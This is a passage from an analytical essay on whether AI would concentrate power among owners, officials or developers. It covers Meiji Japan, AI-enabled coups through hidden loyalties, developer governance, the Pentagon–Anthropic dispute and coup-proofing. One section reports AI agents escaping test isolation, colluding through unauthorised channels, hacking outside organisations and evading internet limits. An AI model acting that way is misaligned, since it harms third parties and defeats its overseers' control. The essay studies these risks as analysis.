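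Japan's samurai, whom Carvalho mentions as a class that new weapons made obsolete, show how such pressure can work. Most leaders of the government that took power in the Meiji Restoration of 1868 came from samurai families. They feared domination by the Western powers, whose armies were far better equipped, so they introduced conscription in 1873. Peasants with modern rifles then fought better than the samurai could. In 1876 the government banned most samurai from wearing swords and replaced their hereditary payments with bonds. Some samurai rebelled the next year, and the conscript army defeated them.

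These officials dismantled the privileges of their own class because they thought the country would otherwise be too weak. They could have given different orders, but they expected those to lead to foreign rule, so they had little choice about the direction. Yet a small group of them dominated Japanese government for decades and decided how fast to end the payments and what to give in exchange. The case supports Kulveit's claim that a state's needs can override the interests of the people who run it, but the outcome was still rule by a few.

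Japan replaced the samurai with other people, and conscripts and taxpayers could demand something in return for their service. All adult men got the vote in 1925. If officials replaced soldiers and clerks with AI, the AI systems would make no such demands unless they turned out to have aims of their own.

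## AI developers as the people left in control

Officials who replaced their soldiers and clerks with AI would depend on whoever had trained it. Only a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, can train the most capable systems, so a few hundred founders, executives and senior researchers might end up with more influence than any minister or shareholder. Some are also very rich, but unlike other owners, they decide how the systems behave.

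### What developers control

A developer starts out controlling four things. It has the model's weights, the billions of numbers produced by training and needed to run the model. It chooses which behaviour training rewards. It decides who can use the model, because most customers send requests to it remotely and never receive the weights. It also decides what the model will refuse to do.

Shareholders can influence these choices only through the company's board. A president can make laws about them but can't train a model without people who know how. But the developer's advantage may not last.

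| What the developer controls | If others get a copy of the weights | If a government regulates the model | If rivals match the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Nobody can recall a copy | The state could demand an inspection or a copy | They lose much of their value |
| Training aims | Each copy keeps them until someone retrains it | Lawmakers share in setting them | Customers can choose a model with other aims |
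| Access | The developer loses control of it | The state may decide who can or can't use the model | People whom one firm turns away can go to another |
| Refusals | Anyone able to retrain the copy can remove them | The law may add some and forbid others | They work only if rivals refuse the same things |

Developers' most lasting influence over a model is the aims they train into it. Buyers can't change those aims by instructing the model, as Park pointed out, and anyone who steals the model gets its aims with it. Changing them takes skill and computing power, which a rival developer or a large state would have but most buyers would not.

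The leading AI firms' control over access depends on how far behind other developers are. Some developers publish their models' weights, but these open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many tests into one index, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 in late September 2026. The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi reported 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of the other open-weight models in its comparison. People turned away by the leading firms can therefore still get a capable model, but not one of the best.

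A gap in index points doesn't translate neatly into months, and even a gap in months can mean very different things. Suppose that the length of task AI can complete doubles every $d$ months. A developer who is $L$ months ahead can then handle tasks

$$2^{L/d}$$

times as long as its rival can. With a lead of six months and a doubling time of four, that is about 2.8 times. If AI did so much of the research that the doubling time fell to one month, the same lead would mean tasks 64 times as long. Rivals would have to stay six months behind while progress sped up, which they might not if they could also use AI for research. But a lead that is now only a commercial advantage could become something much closer to a monopoly.

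Developers also need somewhere to run their models. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary in the newsletter thezvi on the company's plans to sell shares to the public, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that lists commitments of $111 billion for Google's cloud computing, $110 billion for Amazon's and $31 billion for Microsoft's. Google and Amazon are also investors in Anthropic, but their shares carry almost no votes, so they can't outvote its leaders. They do own machines that the company needs, though, and only contracts and courts would stop them from switching those machines off.

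### Three routes to seizing power

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a few people could use AI to take over a state. The research group Forethought published it in April 2025. The paper starts from the premise that people who want to seize power now need many others to cooperate, and it describes three ways advanced AI could remove that need.

Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them personally instead of to their office. They would then need hardly any supporters. This would mainly help people who already run a government or an army. Developers could obstruct it by training their models to refuse to serve leaders in this way, unless the government could train its own models.

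AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, seeming to serve their buyers while secretly serving someone else, most plausibly the leader of the project that built them. Davidson and his co-authors give the example of military robots that pass their security tests and later carry out a coup. Instilling a hidden loyalty requires control over training, so ordinary owners and officials couldn't do it without a developer's help. If AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, one generation could pass a hidden loyalty to the next with few people in a position to notice.

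The remaining route is for a small group to have exclusive access to AI systems far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people or hacking. The group could be a company's leaders, who have a new model before customers do, or officials with privileged access to it. How much they could do with it would depend on how far it was ahead of other systems in ability, so a six-month lead could be harmless if progress were slow and dangerous if it were fast.

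The proposed safeguards all increase the number of people who could notice or object. Davidson and his co-authors want companies to enforce rules against such uses, auditors to look for hidden loyalties, and several groups to share the most powerful capabilities. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that no single developer could corrupt all of those systems.

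Nobody has attempted such a coup with advanced AI, so the three routes are possibilities inferred from how coups work. They also require AI that can be relied on. Anyone who gave AI systems enough power to overthrow a government would give those systems a chance to keep it if they were misaligned, and could be sure the systems were loyal only after they had handed the power back.

### Who can overrule whom

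Inside the companies, control depends partly on who can refuse the chief executive. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies file before selling shares to the public, describes two groups with special powers. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the directors. Seven co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors.

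The founders hold this power while owning a small part of the company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each has about 240 million ordinary shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Lichtenberg also puts 846.8 million shares at about 5% of the company. By those figures, the seven together own roughly 10% and would keep about 2% after their gifts, but their joint share would still carry 50.1% of the vote.

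Any four of the seven can decide how to cast that vote, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, so Dario Amodei, the chief executive, needs three of the others to agree with him. If there is no majority, the share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. Libnanews' *Anthropic* adds that some decisions need more than a simple majority.

The trust can't dismiss Amodei directly. As NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, it has to act through the directors it elects, and its majority on the board can be fragile. In October 2026, before the company listed its shares, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described a board of seven seats. The trust had filled three of its four seats, and the other three directors were Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president, and an investors' representative. As chief executive, Amodei could break a tie,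 so he would have won any vote in which the trust's three directors opposed the other three.

The trust agreement was not public, so loops could only presume that it let a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. After reading the S-1, thezvi concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. Employees vote on a few such matters through a special class of shares, and their number of votes depends almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity. On this reading, the trustees can restrain the founders only if the employees don't side with the founders.

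This arrangement is meant to outlast the founders. Their special share lapses 450 days after the number of founders in the group has stayed below three for 90 days, according to Libnanews. The trust would still elect most of the board, and ordinary shareholders would elect the rest. The trustees choose their own successors, so up to five people who had never worked together on building AI could become the most powerful people in the company.

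The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, owns 26% of OpenAI's commercial company and can appoint and remove all of its directors. The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety standards. But the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates ultimately decides whether a model is safe enough to release (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*), so the committee would have to overrule him to halt a release.

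Most of the people with the right to overrule the company also run it. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website, nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who discussed the strategy-stealing assumption. He joined in September 2026 and can attend the company's board meetings but not vote. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that the current arrangement protects the mission better than earlier proposals did, but that directors who sit on both boards may find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

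Elon Musk has fewer people to persuade. His rocket company, SpaceX, absorbed his AI company, xAI, and Whitehead writes in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future* that shares with ten votes each give him a clear majority of the votes. She traces this share structure to Alphabet, which owns Google, and to Meta, where founders also kept control while owning a minority of the shares.

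Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, which must consider society's interests as well as their shareholders'. But the board decides how to weigh those interests, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*. This gives directors a legal defence if they put safety before profit, but doesn't require them to. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in Anthropic's prospectus that explicitly requires the company to let the board decide whether to release a dangerous model.

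### How many employees a developer needs

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid". More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, investors also applied pressure, and he was back four days later. Most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. An independent review found that they had acted because trust had broken down, not because of safety concerns, so employees might behave differently in a dispute about a dangerous model. The board still failed the enforcement part of the test of control, because it had the formal authority to dismiss Altman but couldn't make the dismissal last.

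The employees had this influence because OpenAI could hardly have continued without them. If AI did the research, a walkout would matter less, so the share of research that AI does affects who controls a developer.

Anthropic's figure of 26% for August 2026, up from under 1% in February, counts work that Claude "leads" under human supervision, and the company used its own models for the ratings. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, with people still directing it. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. METR's outside investigation of Anthropic found human researchers still in control. The investigation is better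 evidence than either company's self-assessment, but it covered only one company.

These percentages don't show how much power employees have lost. Suppose 95% of the staff walk out. If people do all the research, the company loses 95% of it. If AI does 90% of the work and people do the rest, the company loses only 9.5%, provided AI can carry on without them. If every project includes a step that only people can do, the walkout stops nearly all the research. Employees could therefore keep most of their leverage until AI took over the last of those steps, and then lose it quickly.

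The number of people with leverage could fall much earlier. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, according to thezvi. If only 50 of them could do the remaining steps, the company's leaders would need the consent of less than 1% of the staff. Buying the loyalty of 50 people would be easier, but each of them could do far more damage by refusing. A smaller staff might also mean that fewer employees vote on overruling the trust.

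Companies have a commercial reason to move in this direction. Anthropic's agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for people, so without the waiting each session could in principle produce up to five times as much work. In thezvi's reading of the S-1, the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", in which AI builds better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

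### When the agents exceeded their instructions

The argument that AI developers would be left in control has so far assumed that their systems do what they want. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that some of their systems had not done so.

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents in a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR investigated and reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly, dating back to April.

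OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside evaluations of its models' hacking ability and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. After an agent got around limits on its internet access during training on 20 September, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

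Once the companies knew what had happened, they did well on the obedience and enforcement parts of the test of control, because they could stop the training and withhold the model. They did much worse on finding out in time. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried out the Hugging Face attack, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public. Being able to switch a system off doesn't prevent harm that happens before anyone knows there is a reason to do so.

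The attack also gives some support to the worry that copies of one system could disobey together. Several hundred agents joined an unauthorised attack, and their developer didn't stop it before it succeeded.

These were hacking tests, in which the agents were supposed to look for ways into computer systems, so the results are weaker evidence of how AI would behave in an office or a ministry. METR's account of the agents' motives also doesn't suggest that they were trying to gain lasting power. But in July 2026 OpenAI couldn't keep its agents within the limits of a single test, and a developer who wanted to use hidden loyalties would need systems that followed secret instructions for months or years, in situations nobody had tested.

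## Which of the three groups prevails when they conflict

A developer that can control its AI may still lose that control to an owner or a government that wants something else from the AI. Some people, such as Musk, belong to more than one group, but the groups' power has different sources.

| | Owners of capital | State officials | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What their power rests on | Property rights and votes at shareholder meetings | Command of the police, army, courts and tax offices | Model weights, training and control of access |
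| Whom they still depend on | The state, which enforces their rights, and the managers who run their companies | People who carry out orders, and firms that supply AI | Skilled staff, cloud companies, investors and a tolerant government |
| What can take it away | Confiscation, taxes, or managers who ignore them | Elections, coups or defeat in war | Dismissal, a walkout, theft of the weights, a government ban, or rivals who catch up |
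| Roughly how many people | About 3,000 billionaires, and millions with smaller stakes | Some dozens at the top of each state, and the thousands they need | A few hundred |
| What AI does to their role | Raises their income and replaces their employees | Replaces the subordinates who could refuse orders | Strengthens company leaders and replaces most researchers |

The table suggests that officials should usually beat owners, because owners rely on the state to protect property that it could take from them. It gives no clear answer for officials and developers. A government can arrest a developer, but that doesn't give it a better model, and punishing one developer could leave it without a supplier unless another is willing to step in.

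### Yukos and Ant Group

Yukos was one of Russia's largest oil companies, and its main owner, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, was the richest man in the country. He funded opposition parties and publicly challenged President Vladimir Putin about corruption among officials. Armed officers arrested him in October 2003, and a court later sent him to prison for fraud and tax evasion. The tax authorities claimed more than \$20 billion from Yukos and, in December 2004, auctioned its main production unit to an obscure company. The state oil company, Rosneft, bought that company within days. Yukos went bankrupt, and Khodorkovsky stayed in prison until Putin pardoned him in 2013.

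The former majority shareholders did win abroad. In 2014 a tribunal in The Hague ordered Russia to pay them about \$50 billion, and the Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's last challenge in 2025. Russia has refused to pay. The shareholders can try to seize Russian state property in other countries, but only where a government lets them.

The Chinese state needed much less force against Jack Ma, who controlled the payments company Ant Group. In October 2020 he criticised China's financial regulators in a speech, shortly before Ant was due to sell at least \$34 billion of shares. Regulators summoned him nine days later, and the next day the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the sale. In January 2023 Ma gave up control of Ant, with his share of the votes falling from more than half to about 6%. He kept his liberty and a large fortune. Ant couldn't do business without the regulators' approval,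 so the authorities didn't need to confiscate anything.

Both cases support the prediction that officials beat owners, although neither country had courts that would stand up to its leaders. A list of open conflicts also makes owners look weaker than they are, because an owner who wins through lobbying rarely ends up on it.

Neither government needed the man it defeated, because Rosneft took over the engineers along with the oil wells and Ant's staff kept its payment app running. An AI company would be harder to take over, since its researchers could quit. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to do so, which helped bring Altman back within days of his dismissal. A government that seized an AI company could forbid its staff to work for a rival, but making them do good research would be harder.

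### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, fought Anthropic over how the military could use its AI, Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the dispute began in autumn 2025, when the department asked Anthropic to let it use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

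On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert military systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats contradict each other, since a supplier that might sabotage military systems is a danger to national security, not essential to it.

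Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the military and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Several agencies began cutting off access that day, and Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March.

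The government still wanted Anthropic's product. On 4 March Emil Michael, who heads research and engineering at the department, emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, saying "we are very close here". A few days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the military was still using Claude in the war with Iran, where AI was helping to identify targets. In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency, which the department oversees, was using Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most powerful model.

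The courts ruled both for and against the government. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, and blocked the broad ban. But Hegseth had also excluded the company under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that exclusion by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that Hegseth's judgement only had to be reasonable and that a supplier could be a risk without meaning any harm. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

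The judges also considered what power a developer has after it delivers a model. Lin's order states that Anthropic can't see the department's prompts, can't alter a delivered model or switch it off, and had no technical means of enforcing its restrictions. The majority in Washington nonetheless found that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. On that view, a developer has some power over the buyer through the aims it trains into a model. Park argued the same about managers who buy AI advice.

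The case was still open on 20 November 2026. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear it, and the government had opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. On CNBC on 20 November, Michael called Anthropic "definitely" a supply chain risk and said the department wasn't using Claude for "war activities" (Freedom Bunker 2026, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*).

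A day earlier Anthropic had listed its shares and raised \$81.3 billion, the largest sum any company had raised this way, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Its agreement with the department had been worth up to \$200 million over two years, about 0.25% of that. Anthropic says the exclusion has also lost it billions of dollars of other business, though no court has confirmed that figure. Anthropic could evidently bear losing the Pentagon as a customer. Hegseth's ban on the Pentagon's contractors could have done much more damage, but Lin's ruling removed it.

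Neither side prevailed. The department excluded Anthropic, whose terms it disliked, but it didn't get an unrestricted Claude. Anthropic kept its terms and most of its customers.

The department prevailed over one developer, Anthropic, because it could turn to that developer's rivals. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. If Anthropic's models had been far ahead of its rivals', the department would have had to accept Anthropic's terms, fight with worse AI or force the company to cooperate. Even without such a lead, several parts of the government kept using Anthropic's models after the ban.

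The ruling in Washington may strengthen officials in later disputes. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the government could use the same power against any American supplier whose restrictions get in its way. Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing, described in Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, that companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

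### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, four days after Anthropic lost to the government in Washington, its executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, the agreement says each company should monitor its models during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. Each should also hire an outside auditor and have an independent committee of its board follow up on the findings. The accord is voluntary and contains no penalties, and no agency supervises it.

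Trump called this "tremendous self-policing" (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

The government then set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Michael, who had fought Anthropic all year and still calls it a risk, is one of the task force's leaders. He is responsible for designing the system through which AI companies report incidents, so he will receive Anthropic's early warnings. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force first met on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle the government's approach.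 Its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late reports, but they didn't discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting. Separately, the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, opened an investigation of several AI companies.

On 12 November, officials on the task force asked agencies to limit companies' legal liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, to encourage companies to report them. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, describes this as a shift from threatening AI companies to offering them incentives. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports, from an official statement, that the protection under discussion was for companies that run critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy firms, so it is unclear how much AI developers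 would gain. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*, the administration had not announced mandatory reporting, but it may face more pressure once the Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027.

The accord seems to be weak evidence of state power. The president got the heads of rival companies to sign a promise to him, but they promised little beyond what several already claimed to do, and nothing happens to a company that breaks its word. The state also depends on these firms for information. CNA notes that OpenAI and others disclosed some of their agents' escapes weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. Officials can't punish incidents they don't know about, so offering companies protection from lawsuits in exchange for reports makes some sense.

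I doubt weakness explains the rest. A government that could shut Anthropic out of federal agencies within days could also have asked Congress for penalties, but it seems to have had little wish to. Trump has called data centres "the oil of the next 20, 25 years" and said they make states wealthy, according to IBTimes UK. A ruler who sees AI companies that way wants them to grow, as rulers of oil states want their wells to keep pumping, and he won't regard light rules as a concession.

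The response to a serious breach of the accord would show more about who prevails than the signing did. It would be evidence of state power if the companies complied with a penalty they opposed, and of the state's dependence on a company if officials wanted to act but held back because they needed its models.

### One winner, a merger, or continued rivalry

Repeated conflicts could leave one group in control of the others. The groups might also merge or keep one another in check indefinitely.

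Outsiders would usually notice if one group subdued the others, because owners would lose their shares and freedom, as Khodorkovsky did, or directors would lose their seats. The most likely exception is a developer that subdues a state through hidden loyalties in the AI the state buys, since ministers would go on giving orders as before.

A merger between the groups is harder to notice because none of them has to lose. Officials have force and legal authority, owners have money and computers, and developers have the models, so each can offer what the others lack. The Yukos affair ended partly in a merger of this kind. Igor Sechin, a deputy head of Putin's administration, became chairman of Rosneft in July 2004, a few months before it took over Yukos's main unit. From then on, one person could speak for both the state and the company that gained from the state's decisions.

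An invented scenario in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* shows what could happen after government and AI companies start to govern AI together. Fearing China, the US government puts all American AI development under a council of officials and company executives. The leading company, Apex AI, gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president wants to stop Apex from merging with a rival, the council's economic models predict collapse, and he drops the idea. The officials lose influence within the council because they rely on Apex for their information. A few years later the executives could openly seize power but have no reason to.

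Rose Hadshar, a co-author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, described a similar outcome to Qureshi in an 80,000 Hours interview. In her scenario, the United States still holds elections, but big technology companies run AI systems that help select the candidates. Voters choose whoever offers the best state payments, while a small group decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people believe. An observer would see regular elections and satisfied voters. Signs of a merger would be less dramatic, such as the same people moving between ministries and companies, or officials who never win an argument with a supplier.

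The result looks much messier when the groups keep checking one another. The Anthropic dispute produced contradictory court rulings, leaked memos, public insults and an agency using a model that its parent department had banned. This apparent dysfunction shows that nobody could settle the matter alone.

Rule by a few would follow if one group won or all three merged, because they would no longer need anyone else's help. It would not follow from continued rivalry of this kind, because a group that can't win alone needs allies, who can ask for something in return. Anthropic needed independent judges. Retired military officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity backed it in briefs listed in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Case*. The department needed civil servants to follow the ban and rival companies to replace Claude. OpenAI's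 leaders needed their staff.

In principle, the three groups could also keep competing without outside allies if each had AI to do the work. A few thousand people might then fight over everything while the other eight billion had no influence. I expect that one group would win or the groups would reach a bargain, because nobody outside the contest would have the power to prevent either.

Rivalry also has to survive every conflict, while a lasting victory or merger only has to happen once. Suppose that each year brings one serious conflict, with a 3% chance that it leaves a few people permanently in charge. The chance that the groups are still checking one another after 30 years is then

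$$0.97^{30} \approx 0.40.$$

The 3% is invented, and it matters a great deal whether the outcome is permanent. Russia's rich had lost most of their independence by the end of the Yukos affair, but older concentrations of power have often broken up when a rival state or a later generation challenged them. Hadshar argues that AI could make reversal harder, for instance if one power dominated the world without competitors.

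Attempts to weaken one group may also strengthen another. Hadshar gives the example of audits for hidden loyalties, which would make it harder for a company to stage a coup but would also stop a well-meaning company from building in a way to switch off systems that a government was misusing. Anthropic's two restrictions were a company's check on the government, whether or not one agrees with them. The appeals court's ruling makes such checks more expensive for any company that depends on military contracts, and no elected body has set a legal limit on the uses Anthropic restricted.

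### What changes if AI does the work

Each conflict depended on particular people doing as they were told, or refusing to.

| Conflict | Whose cooperation decided it | If AI did their work |
|---|---|---|
| Yukos | Police, tax inspectors, judges and oil workers | The state would need fewer obedient people to confiscate a company and run it |
| Ant Group | A few regulators, and managers who complied | Little would change, since it takes few people to withhold approval |
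| OpenAI | More than 700 employees | Their threat to leave would lose most of its force |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon | Judges, civil servants and rival suppliers | Suppliers would matter more, and court orders would need systems that obey them |

Governments' victories over Khodorkovsky and Ma are probably the best guide to a more automated future, because AI would make such victories easier. Altman's return to OpenAI is the worst guide, because it depended on employees who were hard to replace.

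The Anthropic case is harder to classify. Lin stopped the broad ban by issuing an order, and officials have so far obeyed it. American judges command no troops, and the marshals who enforce their orders work for the Department of Justice, which answers to the president. A president who ignored a ruling would today rely on marshals, soldiers and clerks to ignore it too, and some of them might refuse. If AI systems did those jobs, the outcome would depend on whether they had been trained to obey the court or the president.

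## Why rulers would keep personal command of armed force

A president who wants AI marshals to obey him and not a court will want the same from AI soldiers, and so will a dictator who worries about his generals. Sceptics of gradual disempowerment can build an argument on this wish:

1. Rulers who lose command of their armed forces often lose their office, liberty or life as well.
2. Rulers know this, and they organise their forces to prevent it.
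3. They would therefore refuse to give an AI system independent command of those forces, even if they let AI run nearly everything else.
4. So at least a few people would still decide how states use force.

There is good evidence that dictators risk losing power to their own armed forces. Coups caused more than two-thirds of the irregular changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002, as McMahon and Slantchev note in *The Guardianship Dilemma* (2015). An elected president in a stable democracy has much less to fear from generals, and so has less reason to keep personal command.

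### The guardianship dilemma

An army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove the ruler. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. They usually conclude that a serious outside threat makes coups more likely, because the ruler has to build a stronger army to meet it. McMahon and Slantchev think this ignores that a general who seizes power then has to defeat the same threat.

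In their model, a ruler chooses a general and decides how strong an army to give him. He then either stays loyal or attempts a coup. After that the outside threat arrives, perhaps an invasion or a rebellion, and whoever governs has to fight it. An army of strength $S$ beats an opponent of strength $X$ with probability $S/(S+X)$, and the ruler's own guards have strength 1. The general stays loyal if

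$$b\,p_T \;\ge\; p_R\,p_T - c.$$

Here $p_T$ is his chance of beating the outside threat and $p_R$ is his chance of beating the ruler's guards. He values his position under the present ruler at $b$ and governing the country himself at 1, and a coup lowers his payoff by $c$. He has to beat both the guards and the threat to enjoy power, so the model multiplies $p_R$ by $p_T$.

The table uses the same values as McMahon and Slantchev's graphs, with $b = 0.25$, $c = 0.30$ and a general 16 times as competent as the ruler. Each column shows the army the ruler would choose, given its cost, if she did not fear a coup.

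| | Threat of strength 1 | Threat of strength 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the army | 3 | 4 |
| Chance that it beats the threat | 75% | 50% |
| Chance that a coup succeeds | 75% | 80% |
| What the general expects from loyalty | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| What he expects from a coup | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| What he does | Attempts a coup | Stays loyal |

The stronger army is the loyal one because a coup isn't worthwhile for its general. He would probably win, but he would then have only an even chance of surviving the enemy.

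When the threat is small, a ruler who knows its size can keep the general loyal by giving him a smaller army. In the example, she can trust him with an army of strength 2.2 instead of 3, which lowers her chance of surviving the threat from 75% to about 69%. No coup happens in the model if both of them know how large the threat is.

McMahon and Slantchev argue that coups happen because generals often know more about the enemy than rulers do. Suppose a ruler builds an army of strength 4 because she expects a threat of 4, but the real threat is 1. The general expects a payoff of 0.34 from a coup and 0.20 from loyalty, so he attempts a coup. If she instead builds an army of 2.2 to reduce that risk and the threat turns out to be 4, her chance of surviving it is about 35%, compared with 50% with the right army. On this account, the danger to a ruler comes from uncertainty about the threat, not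 from the threat itself. This fits two studies McMahon and Slantchev discuss, which found that coups are rarer during wars and international crises, when the enemy is clearly real.

The sceptics' argument is somewhat weaker because rulers do not always keep tight control of armed force. Saddam Hussein loosened his restrictions on Iraq's army during the war with Iran, and a ruler in an open arms race might do the same. The temptation to hand control of force to AI would also be greatest then.

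Human generals rally to their ruler in wartime because they would have to face the enemy themselves if they overthrew him. An AI commander might not have this reason for loyalty, because it might not care whether the state survived or might expect to survive the state's defeat. A ruler would therefore be mistaken to assume that war would keep an AI commander loyal.

### How rulers guard against their own armies

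Coup-proofing is what a regime does to prevent a military coup. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) studies it in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. Rulers there gave the posts that matter most in a coup to relatives and members of their own tribe or sect. They also built a second army outside the ordinary chain of command, and had several security agencies watch the soldiers and one another. Regular officers still got good technical training, which Quinlivan thinks makes them more aware of how easily a coup could fail.

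A ruler cannot rely on family loyalty alone to keep control of armed force. In late 1983 Syria's president, Hafez al-Asad, fell seriously ill and came to suspect that his brother Rifaat, who commanded the largest force in Damascus, meant to succeed him. In February 1984 the president moved other units into the city under commanders loyal to him, and the two sides confronted each other for about a month. Rifaat backed down after the brothers met, and he later went into exile in Geneva. The president kept power because he had split the command of his forces, which prevented Rifaat from taking the capital quickly.

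Such arrangements reduce a country's fighting power. Egypt and Syria each received several hundred new Soviet tanks shortly before they attacked Israel in 1973. Egypt put them in the brigades that led its assault. Syria gave them to the president's guard and to two divisions behind the front, so the troops who attacked first, with the advantage of surprise, had older tanks. The guard lost much of its new armour on the third day in an attack by two battalions. In 1990 Iraq's elite Republican Guard invaded Kuwait without the army's chief of staff knowing, according to his later account.

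Rulers are also limited by the number of people they can trust. The Asads' religious minority, the Alawites, made up about 12% of Syrians. If every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, they would have numbered fewer than 14 per 1,000 Syrians. Quinlivan estimates that keeping order by force can take as many as 20 per 1,000. A loyal minority of that size is barely large enough to police a country and too small to also fill a large field army, so rulers who expect a war have to arm people they trust less.

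Scholars disagree about how well coup-proofing works. De Bruin reports in *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D'état* that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who have armed forces outside military command. *The Myth of Coup-proofing* argues from data on the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013 that such measures give rulers more time but leave the risk of a coup high. McMahon and Slantchev reject the common view that rulers choose loyal but incompetent generals. They found that at least 19 of the 27 members of Iraq's high command kept their posts or were promoted after the war with Iran.

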